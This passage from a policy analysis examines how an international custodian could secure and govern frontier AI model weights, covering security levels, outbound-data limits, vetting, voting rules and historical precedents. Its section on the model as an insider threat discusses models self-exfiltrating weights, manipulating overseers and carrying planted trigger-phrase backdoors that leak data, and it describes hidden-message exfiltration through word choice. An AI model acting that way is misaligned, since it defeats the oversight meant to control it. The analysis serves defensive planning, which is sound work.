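That timetable suggests that no leading developer is at SL5 now, and none appears to have claimed to be. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. In July 2026, RAND wrote that the measures at lower levels are close to practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but this was a guess and not based on an inspection.

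RAND's comment comes from the study of know-how by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, which extends the scale from weights to techniques. They point out that some techniques can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A developer's engineers might have to work beside foreign staff at a joint site, so the developer could lose secrets even if the weights never left.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national American effort to reach the top security level. This would suit a custodian run by the United States and its allies, but would be awkward for one that included China, because the draft standard relies heavily on specifications from American intelligence agencies. China would have to trust those specifications, and the United States would have to let Chinese staff study defences like those that protect its own secrets.

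### A vault and a running data centre

A custodian that only stores models can keep them on encrypted drives in an offline vault, switched off most of the time. Because flash memory can lose data after years without power, staff would have to power up the drives occasionally and check that the encrypted files still matched their recorded hashes. They wouldn't need the decryption key for this.

A data centre that runs the model needs many more precautions:

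| Need | Offline vault | Running data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No network | A closed network, with a separate inner network for machines that hold weights |
| Outgoing data | None, except for approved transfers | A hardware limit on the answers that leave |
| Shielding | For the room where staff handle keys or unencrypted weights | For the whole protected area and the racks inside it |
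| Hardware checks | Drives and the few computers that read them | AI chips, servers, cables, network equipment and their built-in software |
| Two-person rule | During occasional visits | During all operations, repairs and software changes |
| Guards | Armed guards and alarms | Armed guards and alarms, plus a quick way to shut the machines down |

The biggest difference is that the chips have to work on decrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer, but find that current chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the main processor for some of their protection, and manufacturers' security claims don't cover physical attacks.

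Working electronics also give off faint radio signals that may let a nearby spy recover information. The draft calls for metal-shielded racks that cut these signals to a ten-billionth of their original power, though it leaves open whether the racks need that much shielding. It also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected area.

Incoming data is dangerous too, because a question or document can contain text designed to make the model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything it flags. They admit that no existing screening is good enough against sophisticated attackers. For a popular service, the reviewers would also have far too much to read.

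The draft avoids part of this problem because its main use case is a company running a model internally to do AI research, and the draft allows no external network connections. A custodian that answered questions from users around the world would have a harder task than the one in the SL5 plan. RAND hoped that engineers would eventually build sealed devices that could run and fine-tune a model but never output its weights, though in 2024 it knew of nobody who had built one.

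### Limits on outgoing data

A thief could send out a 2.8-terabyte model (22.4 trillion bits) in about 6 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but would need about 260 days at one megabit per second. A bandwidth limit enforced by hardware works even when the thief controls the software and nobody notices the theft.

The theft could take less time, because the thief doesn't need the full 2.8 terabytes. Kimi K3's published file is 1.56 terabytes, which would take 144 days to copy out. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part of a model is no more than a tenth of its size, since a thief might compress the weights or take only some of them. On that assumption, the theft would take 26 days instead of 260. To protect a model for the several months that open-weight models take to catch up, the custodian would need a limit closer to a tenth of a megabit per second.

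At SL4, RAND limits data transfer over all network connections to about 5% of the weights' size per year. At SL5, it adds a cap of 50 gigabytes a month by any route, including discs. For a 2.8-terabyte model, the SL4 limit allows 140 gigabytes a year and the SL5 cap allows 600, so the fixed cap adds little. A custodian would do better to set every limit as a share of the model's size.

These limits allow few people to use the model at once. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 140 gigabytes a year allows about 1,100 tokens per second. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, the data centre can serve only about 22 people at once. At one megabit per second, it could serve about 600. A million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who took over that connection could copy out the whole model in about four hours.

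The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The figures suggest that whether a limit is suitable depends largely on the number of users. A tight limit would suit a site that served a few dozen inspectors but not one that ran a public chatbot.

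Scher and Thiergart describe a similar restriction, meant instead to stop data centres from secretly training a model together. Each group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast internal connections but very slow ones to everything else. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and that the chips could still generate text efficiently.

Other controls can make the permitted traffic harder to abuse. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that a server send a message only in reply to a request, so that malicious software inside can't start a transfer by itself. They say Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

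A thief could still hide information in the model's choice of words, which the seed test described earlier is meant to catch. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adapts that kind of test so an operator can check after every response without false alarms accumulating. On four models, the test quickly caught attackers who didn't know the random seed. Some attackers who knew the seed avoided detection for 250 responses by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

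At 0.03 bits per token, stealing 2.8 terabytes would take centuries, even at 31,000 tokens per second. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 6,400 words. The thief would also need an encrypted copy of the weights, but the ease of leaking the key is still a good reason to keep it away from any software that can influence the answers.

None of this stops someone from carrying out a drive. A guard who takes five minutes to walk to the car park with 2.8 terabytes in a pocket moves data at an average of 75 gigabits per second. Defending against this requires searches, disabled ports and a ban on personal devices. When staff have a good reason to remove data, RAND recommends using media with less than a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights, such as optical discs.

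### Clearing the staff

Under the draft standard, only people with the highest of five levels of clearance may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. They undergo interviews, close monitoring and new checks every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and they leave open how to screen people who aren't American.

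A custodian with rival members would find vetting staff much harder. A thorough check covers someone's debts, foreign contacts and personal problems, which a hostile intelligence service would also want to know. Hackers widely believed to be working for China stole millions of American clearance records in a breach disclosed in 2015. The United States would be very unlikely to give China more of these records so that it could approve American guards.

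More likely, each state would vet its own staff and the others could reject anyone they distrusted. The International Atomic Energy Agency works somewhat like this, since states can refuse particular inspectors. This right is easy to abuse. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A weights treaty could limit the number of refusals, but a state might then have to admit someone it believed to be a spy.

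Some ordinary rules would also stop making sense at a joint site. For example, the draft standard requires people in the upper tiers to report contacts with foreigners, but most of their colleagues would be foreigners.

Mixed-nationality teams are the best way to manage this distrust. The custodian could require the two people in a protected room to come from rival states. Two people from the same state might both be acting on its orders, but an agent paired with someone from a rival state would have to deceive or recruit that person.

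The number of staff needed rises quickly with the number of states represented. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time staff once holidays and illness are included. Keeping a pair from two states on duty takes about ten people, and a team with one person from each of nine states takes about 45. Any state could also stop work by recalling its staff, unless the rules let someone from another state replace them.

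Large teams make it harder to keep access narrow. RAND suggests that even at SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, or about two for each of nine states. Some of its experts wanted similarly low numbers for all authorised access, while others thought that unnecessary or impractical.

Mixed teams may also be worse at noticing warning signs. RAND cites an American defence study which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where a convicted employee had taken data. Someone working in a second language with foreign colleagues may miss such behaviour, or may report an innocent person for political reasons.

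Rival states have shared guard duty before. From 1947 to 1987, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union took monthly turns guarding Nazi war criminals at Spandau Prison in Berlin. Taking turns would not be safe for model weights, because the state in charge could copy them during its month. Guards from different states would have to work in mixed teams all the time.

### Equipment that each side suspects

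RAND's SL5 requires equipment from suppliers that national security agencies trust. American and Chinese agencies probably wouldn't approve many of the same suppliers. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that every party trusts as "a tall order".

For some equipment, the two sides don't have to agree. Where a secure network connects several buildings, the draft standard puts two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, one after the other. A joint custodian could use one American device and one Chinese device. A spy with a secret way into one would still have to get through the other. Limits on outgoing data can work the same way, because the slower of two limiters sets the speed. But either country could cut the connection by switching off its device.

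This doesn't work for AI chips, because any chip that runs the model holds the decrypted weights. The alternative is to check a random sample. Thiergart and colleagues would test some chips before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that they reject unauthorised software, and would also inspect critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests.

Suppose the custodian orders 200 chips, takes apart 50 at random and installs the other 150. The side that didn't supply the chips would pick the 50 after delivery, so the supplier couldn't keep altered chips out of the sample. If the supplier had tampered with ten chips, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If it had tampered with only one, the sample would miss it 75% of the time.

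A single altered AI chip might not matter much, because a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up about 20 of Nvidia's H100s and each chip would hold only about a twentieth of it. Random selection is less reassuring for servers and network equipment, where one altered device might be enough for a thief to steal the model.

Destroying 50 H100s would cost roughly $1.6 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. The method also works only if inspectors can recognise tampering. A chip has tens of billions of transistors, so a small change made at the factory could be extremely hard to find.

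Builders can hide listening devices in a site during construction. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new embassy in Moscow after finding that Soviet workers had hidden such devices in the concrete. It eventually rebuilt the top floors with American workers and materials. The members of a joint custodian couldn't each insist on using only their own builders, so several states would have to watch the construction and test the materials, which would make the work slower and more expensive.

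### Inspectors who might be spies

Each state would want the right to examine the facility, but an inspector who takes apart a chip to look for tampering also learns how to attack it, and one who traces the cables learns where to place a bug. Governments have reason to take this risk seriously, because American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

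Inspection equipment raises a similar problem. The host may suspect that a scanner brought by the inspectors secretly records data, and the inspectors may suspect that one supplied by the host gives false results. Random selection helps here as well. The host supplies several identical scanners, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and another to take home and dismantle. The scanner they used may have recorded secrets, so it stays in the building until it is destroyed in front of both sides.

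Watching only the exits also limits what inspectors learn about a site. From 1988 to 2001, under a treaty banning certain missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a banned missile. Guards looking for a stolen drive would have to search every person, bag and toolbox, but they wouldn't need to see the machines or learn how they worked.

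### Choosing the site

RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, but it warns that companies will find it much harder to secure them in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets. An international custodian has to plan for its host's intelligence services doing this wherever it builds, because at least one member is likely to distrust the host.

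Split keys protect a vault's contents even if the host country seizes the building. The custodian could also put the vault in a small country with stable laws and little frontier AI industry. Such a country would have less use for the weights, though it might be worse at keeping out spies from larger states.

A running data centre needs enough electricity, chips and engineers, so there are fewer places to put it. Its guards couldn't defeat the host's army, but they might only need to delay it long enough to cut the power. The decrypted weights would then soon disappear from the chips' memory, and the copies on the drives are encrypted. The draft standard calls for a response to alarms within five minutes in areas where protected material is outside locked containers, so a custodian might try to finish the shutdown within that time.

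An emergency shutdown switch is useful only if the guards know they are under attack. A host that had secretly altered the equipment could copy the weights without sending in soldiers. The switch would also let any state whose guards could reach it interrupt the service. Requiring two states to use it together would prevent some abuse, but it might use up valuable minutes during a raid.

A second site would make the custodian less dependent on one host, but it would add another place to guard, as well as the route between the two sites. The draft doesn't allow a direct link between the inner networks at different sites, so staff would have to move a whole model on encrypted drives, with a mixed-nationality escort.

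### The model as an inside threat

A model that never runs can't do anything, so those guarding the vault need to worry only about people. In a data centre where the model is running, it may try to escape or help someone steal it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its weights to hardware outside its developer's control, even before training is complete. It might also manipulate the people overseeing it.

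In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which AI agents left their test environments. Those incidents make it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model could escape from an SL5 facility, though they don't show that one could.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat. Many defences against spies, including the limit on outgoing data, also work against such a model. The shielded racks may help too, because an advanced model could conceivably send a message by varying a machine's radio emissions. The first draft doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at misaligned models.

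All code that runs on the inner network, near the weights, must pass tests and carry an approved signature, and staff may not write and run programs there interactively. Experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place on separate machines with few privileges. These restrictions would slow repairs and research, and a custodian under pressure to restore a popular service might be tempted to make exceptions.

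Joint custody adds the risk that a depositor has prepared the model to act as its agent. Thiergart and colleagues worry about outsiders planting hidden behaviour through training data, but a depositor could plant it too. The model might behave normally until it saw a particular phrase, then start leaking information in its answers. Comparing the deposited model with the public service wouldn't reveal this if the public model had the same hidden behaviour. The other members would have to treat the model's answers as untrusted and refuse to let it write or approve software for the facility that holds it.

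## Deciding who may use the weights

Once the weights are in a guarded vault, the members still have to agree on what anyone may do with them. The rules must allow use in an emergency without letting the custodian approve requests so easily that the weights are no longer protected. The evidence on how strict the rules should be comes from draft treaties, an old satellite organisation, the two laboratories that hold the world's smallpox virus, and AI companies' complaints about copying.

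### From no use to destruction

The table lists uses from most restrictive to most permissive, with destruction last because it makes all the others impossible. The right-hand column is a suggestion, based on the principle that irreversible uses should need approval from more members.

| Use | What gets out | Who should agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, if the vault holds | Nobody |
| Safety testing on site | Results, which may show attackers what the model can do | The custodian's technical staff, after telling the depositor |
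| Answering queries from inside | Answers that others can use to train their own models | Members set general rules, and the director approves each user |
| Fine-tuning | A new model that nobody has tested, if it leaves the site | The depositor and a majority of members |
| Transfer to a licensed body | A full copy | The depositor and two-thirds of members |
| Return to the depositor | A full copy, though under escrow the depositor already has one | The director under escrow, or two-thirds of members under sole custody |
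| Publication | Everything, permanently | The depositor and every member |
| Destruction | Nothing, but investigators lose the evidence | The depositor and two-thirds of members, after any investigation ends |

Even safety testing needs a rule about disclosing results. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty says the technical body could share summaries of its tests but would keep the details secret. The director-general could release the details only if that was necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A custodian with more modest aims would want a lower threshold for disclosure. For example, if a held model can break into a common type of hospital software, the software's maker needs to know, preferably before anyone else.

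A limit on the computing power used for fine-tuning would prevent major upgrades but not dangerous small changes. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. Twenty H100 chips, roughly enough to hold a model the size of Kimi K3, would take about two months at full speed to reach that limit. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less computation. To catch such changes, a custodian would have to look at the training examples and test the fine-tuned model.

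Under sole custody, destroying the weights could backfire, even though it seems like the safest choice. If one member had secretly kept a copy, destroying the custodian's copy would leave that member with the only one. Under escrow, destruction sacrifices little.

### What passes out through answers

Another developer can train its own model on the answers a model gives to queries, and so acquire some of that model's abilities, even if the weights never leave the building. Developers often use this method, called distillation, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It says they collected Claude's answers to train on directly, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade work, producing scores that a weaker model can learn from.

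Anthropic's accusations grew during the year:

| Claim made in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | April to June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
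| September | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The June figure comes from a letter to US senators, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The September figures come from a company report that accused seven Chinese developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

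Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies in its February announcement bought access from resellers running networks of false accounts, one of which had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Every request in Alibaba's later campaign reportedly carried the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

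OpenAI also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and alleged in an advisory that they had extracted "billions of tokens" from leading American models since at least late 2024. The agencies also alleged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, as Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports.

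All these accusations come from the companies' competitors and from a rival government. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier ones, saying that Beijing takes protecting intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* quotes Erik Cambria, a professor in Singapore, who calls the line between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry". It also reports that Austin Horng-En Wang, a RAND political scientist, suggested Anthropic's February announcement may have been meant to strengthen the case against selling chips to China. The announcement did argue for chip controls.

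Even if the counts are right, they measure traffic, not how much ability the copiers gained. One exchange could be a single sentence or a long programming session. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution's more cautious view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to American models with much less computing power.

A custodian couldn't depend on the methods that Anthropic uses to catch copiers, such as looking for coordinated false accounts, because a member state would have a right to ask the model questions and could save the answers. The limits on outgoing data that protect the weights would also do little to prevent distillation. The limit of 140 gigabytes a year for a 2.8-terabyte model, described earlier, allows about 35 billion tokens. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, that is 35 million exchanges, more than twice the total in Anthropic's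 February claims.

A much smaller service could still give away a useful number of tokens. If 100 officials each received 10,000 tokens a day, they would collect 365 million a year. On the same assumption about length, DeepSeek's alleged campaign in February came to about 150 million.

The custodian could reduce the loss by hiding the model's reasoning, setting a quota for each member and limiting each user to particular tasks. For example, a user who needs a software fix could receive only the fix. There is some evidence that defences help. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable, found its protections harder to get past, and moved to an older model, though this is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. But stricter limits make a service less useful. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against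 making their products easy to use, and a custodian would have the same problem.

### A central service or licensed copies

Belfield expects that a central service answering members' questions would be more secure and less open to misuse than sending the weights to licensed bodies in each country. Licensing could be more efficient and shorten delays.

The shorter delays are a minor benefit for most purposes. A message's round trip between Tokyo and a data centre in Virginia takes about a fifth of a second, much less time than the model takes to write its answer. Two other differences matter more.

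Whoever runs a model can usually read the questions users send it. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days and showed them Claude's answers. Anthropic could see what those customers had asked. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) says that some of the exchanges in Anthropic's September report contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. A defence ministry that asked a central service to check its software for weaknesses would be showing the operators, possibly including a rival's staff, where to look for them. Secure enclaves might hide the questions, but only if the hardware resists attack.

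The other difference is that the central site has an off-switch. If a member misuses the model, the custodian can cut off that member's access the same day. But the host government may be able to use the switch too, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. A licensee with its own copy can keep working through a political dispute, but the custodian can't reliably withdraw the licence, because the licensee may have made another copy.

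Each additional licence also raises the risk of theft. As an illustration, if ten licensees each had an independent 2% chance of having the weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%.

A custodian could combine the two options according to each model's age. It would offer a new model only through the central site, then license copies once open-weight models had nearly caught up. By then a leak would do less harm, and members would still get a version that nobody else could switch off. This wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted guaranteed access to the best model, but no arrangement can offer that without giving the government a copy.

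### The two smallpox stores

The rules for smallpox show how rivals can both keep something dangerous and still control its use. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and its last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. The next year Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in the same building. The World Health Organization (WHO) was already asking laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to an approved centre. By 1984 only two approved stores remained, at the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta and at an institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a Siberian laboratory that had worked on Soviet biological weapons.

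The United States and Russia, not the WHO, hold and guard the two stocks of smallpox virus, under common rules set by the WHO's members. Scientists need WHO approval, given on the advice of an expert committee, before they work with live virus. WHO teams inspect both laboratories about every two years and publish their findings. No other institution may hold more than a fifth of the virus's genome, and nobody may put smallpox genes into related viruses.

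The rules were supposed to be temporary. In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has one vote, agreed that both countries should destroy their stocks by 30 June 1999. A month before the deadline it allowed them to keep the virus until 2002 for research on drugs, vaccines and tests. In 2002 it let the research continue without setting a new date. Reviews in 2007, 2011 and 2014 also ended without a date for destruction, and both stocks still exist.

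Many governments wanted the smallpox virus destroyed, but the United States and Russia wanted to keep it. They argued, among other things, that somebody else might have a secret supply. There was some reason to worry about secret programmes. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had made the virus by the tonne after the world had eradicated the disease.

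Carelessness was a problem too. In July 2014 a US government scientist found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a cold-storage room at the National Institutes of Health. Two still contained live virus. The CDC destroyed the vials the following February in front of WHO observers. Decades of inspections at the two approved stores had missed them because nobody had thought to look in that room.

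This history is an encouraging precedent for approving and inspecting research. The United States and Russia have accepted the same rules through long periods of hostility, and neither had to give its stock to the other or to the WHO. But neither country gives up much by following them, since smallpox earns no money and only a few scientists want to use it. The same two governments might be much less patient with a committee that decided whether their companies could serve customers.

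The record on destruction is worse. Every country had an equal vote, but this mattered little because two of them held the smallpox virus and wanted to keep it. Destroying the stocks would also achieve less now. In 2018, Canadian scientists described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. The smallpox genome has been public since the 1990s, so a skilled group could try the same with smallpox, much as a developer could train another model after a custodian had deleted the first.

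### Three ways to decide

Intelsat, which MacAskill uses as a model for an AI project, gave each member votes according to how much it was likely to use the satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes the rules of Intelsat's first agreement, from 1964. The United States made the most international telephone calls, so it started with 60.1% of the votes. A limit on new members' votes kept the American share from falling below 50.5%.

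For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. If members couldn't agree within 60 days, this requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets and satellite launches. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A new agreement in 1973 limited the United States to 40% of the weighted votes and added an assembly with one vote per country.

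The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives most of the power to an Executive Council that initially has only two members, the United States and China. The council can act only if both agree, and either can veto a decision by the technical body. The two countries may invite others to join their discussions, but not to vote. The technical body's director-general can change some limits on training, chips and research immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

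These rules suit a treaty meant to prevent actions such as training runs. If the American and Chinese inspectors disagree about a run, it doesn't happen, which MIRI considers the safe outcome. But when a member needs a model to defend itself, doing nothing may be dangerous.

Under equal voting, each member has one vote and a majority decides, as in the IAEA's General Conference. Belfield considers equal voting, weighted voting and unanimity for an American-led project, and warns that any of them could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted.

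### An emergency request

Suppose a custodian has nine members, including the United States, China and Japan. Attackers start shutting down Japanese hospitals through an unknown software flaw. Japan asks the custodian to run a model it holds that could find the flaw and write a fix. Japan suspects the attackers work for China but can't prove it.

Under Intelsat's rules, the United States can block approval whether the decision is routine or important. If it is routine, the United States has enough votes to approve it alone, perhaps within hours. If it is important, Japan also needs partners whose votes, added to its own, reach 12.5%. That requirement falls after 60 days, which is far too late for the hospitals.

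Under MIRI's rules, China would have to approve a defence against an attack that Japan blames on China. It might agree, since refusing would look like an admission, or it might ask for evidence first. The draft treaty gives a state five days to answer an inquiry in a dispute, which is quick for diplomacy but very slow for a hospital. The director-general's emergency power doesn't cover access to models, but a custodian could write a similar power that does.

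With equal votes, Japan needs the support of four other members, and no single country can stop it. But if an American company had deposited the model, the other members could use it over American objections. The United States would probably refuse to join on those terms.

To compare the rules roughly, assume that a member other than the United States or China makes a request and always votes for it. Every other member has an independent 80% chance of approving a justified request within a day, and a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one. For the Intelsat rule, assume also that the eight members other than the United States have equal shares, so that any three of them together reach 12.5%.

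| Rule | Justified request passes within a day | Unjustified request passes |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's rule for important decisions | 80% | 1.5% |
| Agreement between the United States and China | 64% | 1% |
| Equal votes, with five of nine needed | 99% | 0.5% |

Equal votes do best on both counts because one country's mistake or absence rarely changes the result. That advantage depends on the members judging independently. If a large state made an unjustified request and could tell three other members how to vote, it would need only one vote from the remaining five, and its chance of success would rise to 41%.

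Whatever the voting rule, the custodian could set most of the conditions for using the weights in advance. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan works this way. Its members agreed on the release criteria before anyone needed fuel. For a cyberattack, the criteria might require that a named type of service is under attack, that the custodian's own experts have seen evidence of it, and that the model runs only inside the site and only for a few days.

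The custodian would also have to decide who gets the answer. Anyone who knows about a flaw can use it to attack everyone who hasn't installed the repair, and a member could invent an emergency to learn of one. It would be safer to send the fix to the software's maker than to the government that asked for it. Attackers can often work out a flaw by comparing the software before and after a fix, so the other members should get the fix at the same time as Japan.

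### How the process could fail

Deadlock is likely whenever rivals have vetoes, so the treaty should specify what happens if they can't agree. Refusal is the right default for transfer or publication, but safety tests should go ahead unless members vote to stop them. Intelsat's rule of lowering the voting threshold after a delay could help in emergencies if the custodian measured the delay in hours. Approval might require two-thirds of the members at first and a simple majority after six hours. The same rule would be dangerous for transfers, because a simple majority could wait for the threshold to fall and then release the weights.

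A large member can dominate a custodian without having the most votes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gives each country one vote, but in 2002 the United States paid more than a fifth of the budget and wanted to remove the director-general, José Bustani. After the United States issued warnings about funding, members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the following year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he didn't get his job back.

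Intelsat's requirement for partners and its later 40% limit reduced American control over votes, but neither would have helped Bustani. A custodian would also need financial protection, such as several years of contributions paid in advance and a limit on the share that any country may provide. MIRI's draft instead has the members of the Executive Council pay the whole regular budget, so either the United States or China could nearly halt the technical body by not paying.

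The power to act alone in an emergency also makes a director a target for threats. MIRI's draft has two protections: the council can recall the director-general, and emergency changes expire after 30 days. Expiry works for a change to a training limit, because the council can restore the old limit, but it can't retrieve weights that have been copied. The director of a weights custodian should therefore be able to stop a use or approve a short series of queries, but never to move or publish the weights. If member states hold shares of the encryption key, a director under threat can't decrypt the weights alone.

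MIRI proposes a four-year term for the director, renewable once, and reappointment would need both American and Chinese approval. A director who hoped for a second term would have a reason to please both governments, or at least not to anger either. A single longer term would remove that pressure.

Better staffing would prevent some delays in decisions. Each member would need a delegate on call at all hours with authority to vote, because waiting for instructions from home might add a day. The director could immediately approve queries that met the agreed criteria, and members could then review them within 24 hours and stop them if necessary. Regular drills would show how long the whole process took, including bringing the model out of storage and loading it onto the chips.

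### The danger of a powerful custodian

A custodian that held the strongest AI could itself become dangerous, even if nobody stole the weights. Its officials could use the model to spy on opponents or break into computer systems. Companies could lobby the custodian to keep competitors out. A member government could use its approved access to suppress dissent at home. Outsiders would find it hard to correct the custodian's bad decisions, because nobody else would have an equally capable model.

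Supporters of joint control reply that dividing power prevents any one state from using the model as it likes. Belfield compares an allied AI project with the Manhattan Project, which the US government hid from the vice president and most of Congress. A joint project would have to explain its plans to several governments, which could object or leave. He thinks an American president would find it hard to secretly persuade allies and companies to support a surprise attack, so rivals would have less reason to fear one.

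How well this works depends on the powers the partners have. In Belfield's own version, allies have no formal vote, and an ally that left in protest could not take the model with it. Under MIRI's rules, the United States and China could each block the other, which is a much stronger restraint. But strong vetoes make it harder to approve a good request, as the hospital example shows. A custodian has to trade fast decisions against tight restraint on its members, although it can choose differently for different uses.

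Divided control also does little to protect people outside the group. Nine governments that keep watch on each other could still agree to use the model against a tenth. They might all tolerate surveillance of citizens because each wants to do it too. To protect outsiders, the treaty would need to prohibit some uses regardless of how members vote, and let independent auditors see the logs. It could also require the custodian to publish every access decision after a delay, and reserve some seats for countries with no AI industry.

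The danger depends on what the custodian is allowed to do. A few companies already have great power through their models, and a custodian with sealed escrow copies that it can't run adds very little to that concentration. Sole custody and a single joint project add far more, because they remove the competing developers who could expose the custodian's abuses or offer an alternative to its model. The case for strong vetoes and outside auditors is therefore strongest for designs that give the custodian the most control.

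## Whether the custodian would be the most attractive target for theft

A vault that held several leading models would be an obvious target for theft. If its defences were weaker than the developers' own, a scheme meant to keep dangerous models from thieves would make them easier to steal. No such vault exists, so the evidence comes from arguments about combining AI projects, simple arithmetic, and the record of attacks on international organisations and AI companies.

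### The case against one vault

A spy who wants the best models of three companies currently has to break into all three. The companies have different buildings, staff and software, so a method that works against one may fail against another. If the spy gets only one model, defenders still have two that the spy lacks, and they can use those to find and fix weaknesses that the spy might use the stolen model to attack.

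With a single vault, one successful break-in gets everything. More governments would also have a reason to try. A state outside the treaty might have no other way to get the models and might fear what the members planned to do with them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* warns that merging Western AI development into one project could provoke more serious attacks. Attacks might also start earlier, leaving less time to build defences. A very large project could have more weak points than several smaller ones, because it would have more people and buildings to protect.

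Including several governments makes security even harder, as MacAskill concedes in his note for Forethought. The uranium enrichment company Urenco shows how a partnership can create opportunities for theft. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment centrifuges together. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, saw secret German designs partly because the partnership meant the Dutch needed someone to translate them. He left for Pakistan in 1975 and used what he had learned to build its enrichment programme.

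Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralised American project without enough caution and security might damage national security more than leaving AI development to private companies would.

### The case for one strong defence

A thief who would be satisfied with any leading model can target the company with the weakest security. Raising every company to the highest standard may be impossible, since reaching the top of RAND's security scale probably requires help from intelligence agencies. A government might be able to provide that help to one site but not to several.

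Forethought accepts much of this argument. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and possibly fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one company and closer ties to government experts. But Forethought doubts that a merger is necessary, because the US government could provide strong security to several companies or require them to pay for it themselves.

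MacAskill also thinks that a monopoly on developing AGI would make the weights easier to secure. That benefit depends on nobody else having an equally good model. An international project that replaced private developers might meet that condition, but an escrow vault could not, because every depositor would keep its own copy.

The custodian might not be the most attractive target. A developer has unreleased models, training code, and engineers who know how to build the next model, while a vault might contain little besides finished weights. A government that wanted to catch up with the leading developers and keep pace would still have good reason to spy on them.

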